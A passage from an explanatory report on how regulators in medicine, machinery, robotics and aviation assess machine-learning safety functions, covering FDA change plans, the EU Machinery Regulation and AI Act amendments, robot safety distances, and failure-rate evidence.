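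The plan would not allow the manufacturer to offer the same pump to children under six, even if the network did well on their recordings. That would change whom the device is for, and the FDA assessed its risks for adults. Letting the network exceed the maximum dose would also need a new application, because the dose limit was one of the reasons for accepting prediction errors.

A plan also has to prevent the manufacturer from passing just by retrying. If it tests 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test recordings adds the risk that engineers gradually tune the network to them. Using fresh recordings for each release prevents this tuning, but repeated attempts still require a stricter pass mark or a limit on their number.

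This arrangement gives a regulator more to examine than the Dutch proposal for company audits, because the FDA can assess each planned change and the test it must pass. It still wouldn't catch a side effect that nobody thought to test for, such as Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Devices that advise and devices that decide

Since 2016, American law has excluded some medical advice software from its definition of a medical device. Software for health professionals is excluded if, among other conditions, it does not analyse images or signals and the professional can review the basis for its recommendation. The insulin pump cannot qualify because it doses the patient without anyone's approval.

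Software that interprets medical images counts as a medical device whether it advises a doctor or acts alone, but the evidence required differs. Developers can test an advisory device by comparing doctors' results with and without it, but they have to compare an autonomous device's own results with the correct diagnosis. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

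If an advisory device misses 10 of every 100 cases of a disease and the doctor catches seven of those, three go undiagnosed. To be as safe, an autonomous device would have to miss no more than three on its own. But if doctors come to trust the advisory device and catch only two of the ten, eight cases go undiagnosed. A record from attentive doctors can therefore make an advisory device look safer than it is, as a record from attentive drivers can for Tesla's supervised system. Fixing a bad update is also more urgent in an autonomous device, because no doctor can catch the error before it affects the patient.

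### Safety functions in machines and robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers products from saws to warehouse robots. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a short list of products needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A machine with such a system built in also needs a notified body, which has to assess only that system.

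The regulation also covers self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must make it possible to record safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machines' behaviour evolves.

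"Self-evolving" clearly describes a machine that keeps learning in the factory, but it is a weaker fit for a network that engineers train once and freeze. If the term excludes frozen networks, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment for the components that are hardest to check by conventional means. Including frozen networks is better for safety, because the risk doesn't depend on whether the weights can still change.

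Many robots avoid the question because their safety functions contain no machine learning. Suppose a robot arm uses a trained network to pick parts from a box, while a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone comes near. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the arm then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The scanner must therefore react at a distance of at least

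1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

plus an allowance for measurement error. The network can pick the wrong part without endangering anyone outside that distance. This is the run-time assurance arrangement described earlier, and factories make it easy because stopping is usually safe.

The main robot standards support this division. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses, and ISO 13482 covers service robots that work close to people. They draw on ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by their rate of dangerous failure. At performance level d, common for industrial robots, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate a scanner's rate from its components' failure records. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a camera and a network that recognises people,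 no such calculation would cover the network's mistakes. Showing by operation alone that the new system meets the limit would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which 340 robots running day and night would accumulate in about a year.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in products that need third-party assessment under certain EU laws. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

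The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically qualify. The second half of the definition still matters for autonomous machines. A driverless taxi's planner is designed to drive, not to prevent harm, but its failure would clearly endanger people. The robot's part-picking network probably falls outside the definition as long as the scanner works independently of it.

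Even for a safety component, the Act applies directly only in some sectors.

| Product | How the AI Act reaches it |
|---|---|
| Medical device | Directly, alongside medical device law |
| Car | Through vehicle law, which must take the Act's requirements into account |
| Aircraft | Through aviation law, on the same terms |
| Machine or robot | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

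The driverless taxi's maker will therefore deal with vehicle regulators and not go through a separate AI assessment. Machinery joined this group only with the July amendment, under stricter wording. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements "into account", whereas its new machinery rules must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected". The aviation wording leaves EASA more room, because a regulator can take a requirement into account and still depart from it.

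The amendment also postponed the main compliance dates. High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, and the new machinery requirements must apply by the same day. The standards that show manufacturers how to comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted the dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Companies can now plan, though they may again face a deadline before the standards are finished.

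A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a type before its deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption spares companies from redesigning proven products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. An insulin pump maker might keep an older network because a better one would bring the whole product under the Act. This effect is weaker for devices already under the Act, because changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This rule is similar to the American change plan.

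### Why the sectors differ

Aviation regulators are cautious about critical uses partly because testing can supply only limited evidence. The table uses the FAA's limits for each severity of failure and assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 4 days |
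| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 years |

Evidence of careful development fills this gap for conventional software, but nobody yet knows how well the corresponding evidence for a trained network predicts its failures. Until someone does, it makes sense to start with applications where a fleet's operating record can reveal a mistake.

Aviation regulators can also wait to approve landing cameras that rely on machine learning, because airliners already land safely without them. Driverless taxis have no such alternative, because nobody can write conventional code that recognises pedestrians reliably. Road regulators therefore have to either accept learned perception or do without driverless cars. Waiting could be harder to justify for small aircraft at airfields without radio guidance, where a camera might prevent accidents that happen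 now.

Engineers get far more feedback in medicine than in aviation. A glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes, so 1,000 patients supply 288,000 predictions a day that engineers can check half an hour later, while the 100 aircraft, on two-hour flights, make 150,000 landings in a year. Episodes of dangerously low glucose are also common enough for an informative test on 1,000 of them, so the FDA can set a useful pass mark in advance. However, a frozen medical model can become less accurate as sensors, treatments and patients change, whereas runways change slowly.

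An error in one pump usually harms one patient, far fewer than the hundreds of people an airliner carries. But a faulty update that reaches every pump overnight can harm many patients, and testing for rare deaths is no easier in medicine than elsewhere. These are reasons to install even an approved change in a few pumps first.

Frozen and changing models differ less than they seem to, because engineers in both aviation and medicine can retrain a model, test it and install the new version. The FDA is willing to approve some of those changes in advance, while EASA's proposal has no comparable provision. An aircraft manufacturer with a well-measured Level 1 display could reasonably ask EASA for one.

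Factories have needed neither approach for most robots, since a fence or a scanner can keep people safe whatever the learned software does. That protection is less effective for humanoid robots. Cutting the power stops a robot arm, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. It needs a working controller to reach a safe state, and if that controller is learned, the manufacturer has to show that it works in an emergency.
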